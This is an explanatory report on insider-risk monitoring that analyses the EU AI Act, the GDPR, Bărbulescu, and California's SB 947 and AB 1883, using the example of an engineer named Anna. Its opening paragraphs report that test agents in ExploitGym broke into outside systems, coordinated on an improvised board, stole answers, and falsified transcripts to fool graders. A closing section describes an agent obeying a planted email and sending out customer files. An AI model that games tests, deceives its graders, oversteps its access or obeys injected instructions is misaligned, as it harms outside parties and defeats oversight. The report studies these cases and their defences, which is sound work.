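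Knowing the source of suspicious activity too early may encourage complacency. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but activity from a company's own test may seem less threatening than the same activity from a stranger. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

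The motive mattered much more for preventing another attack. If the agents had only wanted to steal answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on hiding the answers better. Since they were also trying to satisfy an imagined scorer on tasks they couldn't solve, OpenAI is training its models to report broken tasks or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It is also expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders could discourage cheating, but the agents had tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected this kind of check.

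In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that it uses for its public products. This suggests that the agents had no fixed desire to break into other companies. But the experiments changed several things at once, so they don't show whether the models cared less about passing the test or had only received clearer limits on how to pass it.

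## What employers may infer about employees: European law and US contrasts

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion could read the agents' complete reasoning, because no law gives an AI agent a right to privacy. Employees do have privacy rights, and what an employer may infer about their feelings or plans depends on the country, the kind of data and how the employer uses the result.

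Suppose Anna, the engineer who complained about a promotion round and then copied design files, works for a company with offices in Lyon and San Diego. The company uses one system to score all its staff for insider risk. The system counts the files they copy and searches their emails and chats for signs of resentment. It also analyses the sound of their voices in recorded calls and the rhythm of their typing, and uses performance reviews from HR. Analysts investigate the people with the highest scores, and HR decides whether to discipline or dismiss anyone.

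### Europe's ban on inferring emotions at work

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The original 2021 proposal did not include this ban, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). The ban has applied since February 2025, both to companies that sell such systems and to employers that use them. National authorities have had the power to enforce it since August 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

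Lawmakers doubted the science because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They also thought employees were in a weak position to refuse.

The clause containing the ban doesn't mention biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or movements. But the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, limit the ban to emotions inferred from such data. The Commission does this to be consistent with the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. That definition also covers intentions, so the Commission reads the ban as covering them too. The law firm Freshfields understands the guidelines the same way.

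The ban would therefore apply if a camera system predicted from Anna's posture that she was about to steal something, even if the system never labelled her angry. But the Commission says the ban does not stop a supermarket or bank from using cameras to spot a customer who is about to commit a robbery, as long as there are sufficient safeguards and the cameras don't track employees.

Whether the company may infer emotions from Anna's communications depends on what the software measures. The Commission counts typing rhythm and voice as biometric data, so the company may not use either to infer that she is angry, even if it calls anger an "attitude". Software may record that she raised her voice, but not conclude from this that she is angry. The ban does not cover inferring emotions from the tone of written text. The Commission's example is software that analyses the style of an article, which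 is very different from searching an engineer's chats for resentment, but the Commission also excludes from the ban all systems that infer emotions without biometric data.

The tone-analysis products that Proofpoint and Securonix sell therefore seem to fall outside this ban when they process emails and chats. Recorded calls are harder to classify. Software that transcribes a call and examines only the words is probably analysing text, but software that also uses pitch or volume to detect anger is using biometric data.

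This distinction fits the reasons for the ban rather poorly. Software can be just as wrong when it infers resentment from a chat as when it infers it from a voice, and Anna may well mind a stranger's software reading her words more than she minds it timing her keystrokes. The distinction has some merit, since people can choose their words more easily than they can control their voices. But a company that relies on it takes a legal risk. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur points out in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. Member states can also protect workers more strictly.

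### Why protecting files is not a safety reason

The Commission reads "safety" as the protection of life and health, and explicitly excludes protecting property against theft or fraud. It would therefore not accept security as the company's reason for using voice analysis.

It also excludes general monitoring of stress, and says that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work remains prohibited. An employer in Europe therefore may not use employees' voices or typing to find people who need help, even if it intends to support them.

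The exception does allow an employer, for example, to measure the anxiety of someone who works with dangerous machines or chemicals, if lost concentration would put people in danger. Even then, the use must be strictly necessary and limited in time and scale, and the employer may not reuse the data to assess the person's performance. A system that adds every measurement to one risk score would break that last condition. An employer with specific reasons to fear that somebody will attack colleagues presumably has a stronger case than one trying to protect its designs, but would still have to consider less intrusive methods.

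The Commission also allows emotion recognition for an employee's own training, for example in a call centre, if the results never reach HR and can't affect the person's job.

### Predicting a crime from a profile

The article that bans inferring emotions at work also prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. The ban reflects the principle that people should be judged on what they have done. It doesn't apply when AI supports a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

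If the company scored Anna only on her age, nationality and supposed resentment, the score would be based solely on a profile. Adding one trivial log entry wouldn't change this, because the Commission requires any other evidence to be "real, substantial and meaningful". The 40 files she copied to a private folder are a better basis, provided an analyst has checked what happened.

This ban probably does not apply to the company. The Commission applies it to private firms in three situations: when the law gives them police-like powers, when the authorities ask them to act on their behalf, and when they have a legal duty to assess the risk of particular crimes, as a bank does when it screens customers for money laundering. The ban generally does not cover a firm that is only protecting its own interests if any link with crime is "purely accidental and secondary".

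The company could argue that it only wants to keep its designs from leaking. That argument works better for a score labelled "risk of data loss" than for one labelled "probability of stealing trade secrets", since the purpose of the second is to predict a crime. The Commission's discussion of ordinary business uses customers as its example, so its application to employees is less certain.

The separate ban on social scoring applies to private employers. It covers systems that evaluate people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. Singling someone out for extra inspection can count as unfavourable treatment, and the ban can still apply when a human makes the final decision, if the score played a sufficiently important part in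 it. The Commission accepts lawful employee evaluations and fraud detection that use relevant data. Anna's file transfers are relevant to data theft, but the company would come much closer to breaching the ban if it added her household debts and private social media posts.

### Duties that begin in December 2027

A system that avoids all these bans can still be "high-risk", a category for which the AI Act sets duties. The category includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or to decide on dismissals. Anna's score appears to fit, although a vendor might argue that its product evaluates security events, not workers. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

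From then on, the vendor must manage the system's risks, document how it works and test its accuracy. The company must tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system. It must also appoint supervisors who have the training and authority to overrule the system and who understand automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the company to explain the system's role in it.

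The accuracy duty could be the most useful of these to employers. Proofpoint and Securonix publish no recall or false-positive rate for their message analysis, and a company can't supervise a score properly if it doesn't know how often the score is wrong.

### Necessity, notice and automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already covers every component of the system, including the text analysis that the emotion ban doesn't cover. The company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent rarely provides one, because employees can't freely refuse their employer, so companies commonly rely on their legitimate interests. The company must then show that the monitoring is necessary and that its employees' interests don't outweigh its own.

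Monitoring isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would protect the designs about as well. Blocking uploads to private cloud folders would have stopped Anna without anybody reading her chats. The company would have to explain what the message analysis adds, which is difficult without evidence that it works. Proportionality concerns the harm monitoring does to the people it affects. In the earlier example with 10,000 employees, even a perfect detector of severe disgruntlement would flag about 250 innocent people to find 8 or 9 malicious ones.

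The company must also tell employees what data it collects, why, and how long it keeps the data. Before it starts monitoring on this scale, it will normally have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of whether the monitoring is necessary, how it could harm the people affected, and how the company will prevent that harm. A good assessment would include false-positive rates for each language that staff use.

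The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as dismissal. There are exceptions, but even under the most common ones a person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Having an HR manager sign every dismissal may not avoid the restriction. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice considered a German company that scored people's creditworthiness for lenders. It held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If HR routinely dismisses anyone who scores above 90, a court could treat the scoring of Anna as an automated decision too.

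### Reading messages after Bărbulescu

*Bărbulescu v. Romania* is the leading European judgment on employers reading employees' messages. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. He knew that the company banned personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week. When he denied using the account privately, it confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée, and then dismissed him.

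In September 2017, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect the employee's private life and correspondence. The court is separate from the EU and hears cases against states, so it judged how the Romanian courts had handled the dispute, not the company directly. The Romanian courts had not determined whether the employer had warned him that it might read the content of his messages. They also hadn't properly considered whether the employer had a specific reason to read them, or whether a less intrusive method was available.

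The judgment lists what national courts should examine, and each test applies to Anna:

- **Notice:** a rule against private chats isn't enough. Staff need to know beforehand that software reads their messages and what it looks for.
- **Extent:** reading content is more intrusive than recording who wrote to whom. It also matters how long the monitoring lasts and how many people see the results.
- **Reasons:** the employer needs a legitimate reason, and a weightier one for reading content.
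- **Alternatives:** courts should ask whether the employer could have reached its aim without opening the messages.
- **Consequences:** dismissal needs more justification than a reminder of the rules, and the employer should use the results only for its stated aim.
- **Safeguards:** in particular, the employer should not have access to the content before it has given notice.

Automated analysis helps the employer on the second test because analysts see only alerts, so fewer people read Anna's messages. But the software scans everything that everyone writes, all year, whereas Bărbulescu's employer recorded one man's messages for about a week. A company that starts with file logs, and opens messages only when the logs give it a reason to, would be in a much stronger legal position.

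### A French fine for measuring "inactivity"

In December 2024 France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for monitoring its staff excessively. Software on employees' computers took regular screenshots and recorded "inactivity" when someone didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for 3 to 15 minutes. The company could deduct this time from their pay. It also filmed employees continuously, with sound.

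The CNIL objected that an employee who isn't typing may be in a meeting or on the phone. Many insider-risk signals have the same weakness. The screenshots could also capture private emails and passwords. The company had told its staff about the software only orally and had done no impact assessment. Several administrators also shared one account, which made it hard to trace who had looked at the data.

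The amount reflected the company's small size. The decision doesn't rule out all computer monitoring, but an employer that treats a crude measurement as proof of what an employee was doing can expect legal trouble, and a resentment score is arguably cruder than a count of idle minutes.

### The United States: broad permission and California's exceptions

In San Diego the company has far more freedom to collect data. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts interception of messages, but with exceptions for consent and for organisations that provide the communication service. Employers typically state in a policy that they monitor company systems, and have staff accept the policy. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require notice of electronic monitoring. No general federal rule requires private employers to show that reading messages is necessary or proportionate.

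California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, restricts what employers do with the results. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

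The law covers systems that produce a score, classification or recommendation to assist human decisions and that materially affect people. It excludes firewalls, antivirus software and tools that manage logins and access. Insider-risk software isn't on that list. A vendor might still argue that its product is a similar security tool, but unlike antivirus software, which classifies files, it produces a score that classifies Anna.

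The law's weak point is the word "primarily". National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the term is undefined and predicts litigation. But once it is clear that an employer used a system to make a decision, the employer has the burden of proving that it didn't rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules.

The corroboration may also be weaker than it sounds if the reviewer uses the same data that produced the score, rather than witness interviews or personnel files. If the software marks Anna as a threat because of three angry messages, a manager can confirm the result by reading them and agreeing that they are angry. A better check would use different evidence, such as whether her manager had asked for handover notes.

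An employer that dismisses an employee mainly because of a score must give her a separate written notice stating that the employer relied primarily on the system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom to contact. She can also ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data. An earlier draft, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces alongside the final summary, would have given her a copy of the previous 12 months' data. It would also have let workers sue for damages, whereas the final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and a prosecutor can also seek punitive damages.

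SB 947 requires human review only for discipline and dismissal, so nobody has to corroborate a high score that leads to closer monitoring or reduced access. The bill Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered nearly all employment decisions, as well as independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). SB 947 also prohibits employers from using an automated system to infer a protected characteristic, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. That should help an employee whose "perceived injustice" is a discrimination complaint. The law exempts systems that a company needs to comply with federal rules or contracts on national security and defence. Some defence contractors must run insider-threat programmes, so the exemption could cover some of the most closely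 monitored workers in the state.

### Where California is stricter than Europe

AB 1883, which Newsom signed the same day, affects message analysis more directly. From 1 January 2027, it prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state. The law, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) prints in full, is not limited to biometric data, although CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes it as a ban on using such data. The statute's definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects employees' communications.

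| What the system uses | What it infers about Anna | EU emotion ban, as the Commission reads it | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in emails and chats | She is resentful | Outside the ban | Prohibited |
| Words in emails and chats | She plans to take files | Outside the ban | Not an emotional state, so apparently allowed |
| Sound of her voice | She is angry | Prohibited | Prohibited |
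| Typing rhythm | She plans to take files | Prohibited | Apparently allowed |
| File logs | She is copying unusual amounts | Outside the ban | Allowed |

California therefore seems to forbid employers from searching chats for resentment, which the Commission leaves outside its ban. Europe, however, forbids some inferences about intentions that California allows. California's distinction makes more sense for detecting theft, because a message about how to switch off logging is much better evidence than a gloomy one, and an employer could still look for it. But the distinction will be hard to apply, since a vendor could rename "disgruntled" as "elevated departure risk" without changing the software.

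The safety exception is also unclear. AB 1883 doesn't stop employers from using surveillance tools "to ensure safety". A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft shows that this exception originally applied only if the tool contained no AI that inferred emotions. The final text lacks that condition, so an employer could argue that lawmakers meant to permit emotional inference for safety. An employer could also try to stretch "safety" to include data security, a reading the Commission has ruled out in Europe. According to Mondaq's *Three New California AI Statutes*, Newsom asked the legislature to refine the law's scope, so it may change.

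### Which safeguard reduces which harm

How much harm monitoring does depends on more than whether it is legal. Five common safeguards apply at different points between the alert and the decision.

| Safeguard | Harm it reduces | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms in alerts | Analysts judging people by name, ancestry or reputation | The software still reads everything, and the content may identify the person |
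| Separate approval to reveal a name | Searches out of curiosity or spite, and exposure of people whom a first review clears | An approver who always says yes |
| Short retention | Thefts of the data, and later use for other purposes | Anything the employer does before deletion |
| Access to the evidence | Mistakes that missing context could correct | Evidence that is accurate but misleading |
| Right to contest | Wrong decisions that would otherwise stand | The stress and lost privacy of the investigation itself |

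When most alerts are false, requiring separate approval to reveal names can keep many innocent people from being identified. In the earlier base-rate example, an independent second review cut the number of innocent people on the list from 100 to about 10, so a company that waited for such a review would name far fewer of them. But the reviewer has to work from pseudonymised records, and some of the best evidence, such as a manager's explanation, may be hard to get without naming anyone. Pseudonyms also don't always hide identity. In Microsoft Purview, for example, a prompt about a resignation letter can reveal its author.

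Short retention makes slow theft harder to detect. Purview adds up what people send out over 30 days, so a company that deletes its logs after two weeks can't see all of a slow theft. It can partly make up for this by keeping daily file counts longer than the text of messages. The counts reveal much less about someone's life and are usually better evidence of theft.

Access to the evidence helps an employee only if the evidence is specific. Anna can't answer a description like "negative sentiment in workplace communications", but she can explain what she meant if the company shows her the sentence about the rigged promotion round, with the messages before and after it. Investigators may reasonably delay telling her while she could still destroy evidence, but that reason no longer applies once they have copied the records. SB 947 requires notice only when the employer announces its decision,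 and doesn't oblige the employer to reconsider if she objects. Hearing her before deciding would be fairer and would probably lead to a more accurate decision, because she may be the only person who knows why she copied the files.

None of these measures makes resentment a better predictor of theft. They limit what happens to innocent people after the software has flagged them.

### Monitoring an agent exposes its user

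Monitoring an AI agent can also intrude on the person using it, even though it sounds less intrusive than monitoring that person. To judge whether Marta's agent had a reason to open the payroll file, a monitor has to read what she asked the agent to do.

Suppose Marta tells the agent to move her Thursday meetings because she is having chemotherapy. A monitor like AlignmentCheck then receives information about her health even though nobody suspects her of anything. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory may also receive her colleagues' replies. If she used the agent to draft a complaint about her manager, the complaint is in the record too, and an analyst investigating the agent could read it.

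In Europe, instructions that the company can link to Marta are her personal data, so the GDPR's rules on necessity, notice and impact assessments also apply to the agent's logs. If she speaks her instructions, the company is not allowed to infer stress from her voice. In California, AB 1883 should also cover emotions inferred from her typed instructions, since those instructions are an employee's communications.

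SB 947 becomes relevant when an agent's behaviour counts against its owner, as it would in the combined score that CrowdStrike plans. The law defines employee data as any information that relates to an employee, however the employer obtained it. That presumably includes what an agent does under Marta's name. If her agent obeys a planted email and sends out customer files, and the resulting score leads to her dismissal, a human would have to corroborate the decision. But a reviewer who checks only the logs behind the score will find that an agent acting for Marta sent the files. To clear her, the reviewer would also need her original instruction and the planted email.

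A company can reduce this exposure by having the monitor read instructions automatically, showing analysts only its verdict, and requiring separate approval to open the text. It can also give each agent its own identity and score, and warn employees that their instructions are part of the security record. It could delete the instructions sooner than the log of actions. However, an investigator looking into the payroll access six months later would then see that the agent had read 40 people's salaries, but could not tell whether Marta had asked it to check their overtime or book them a restaurant.
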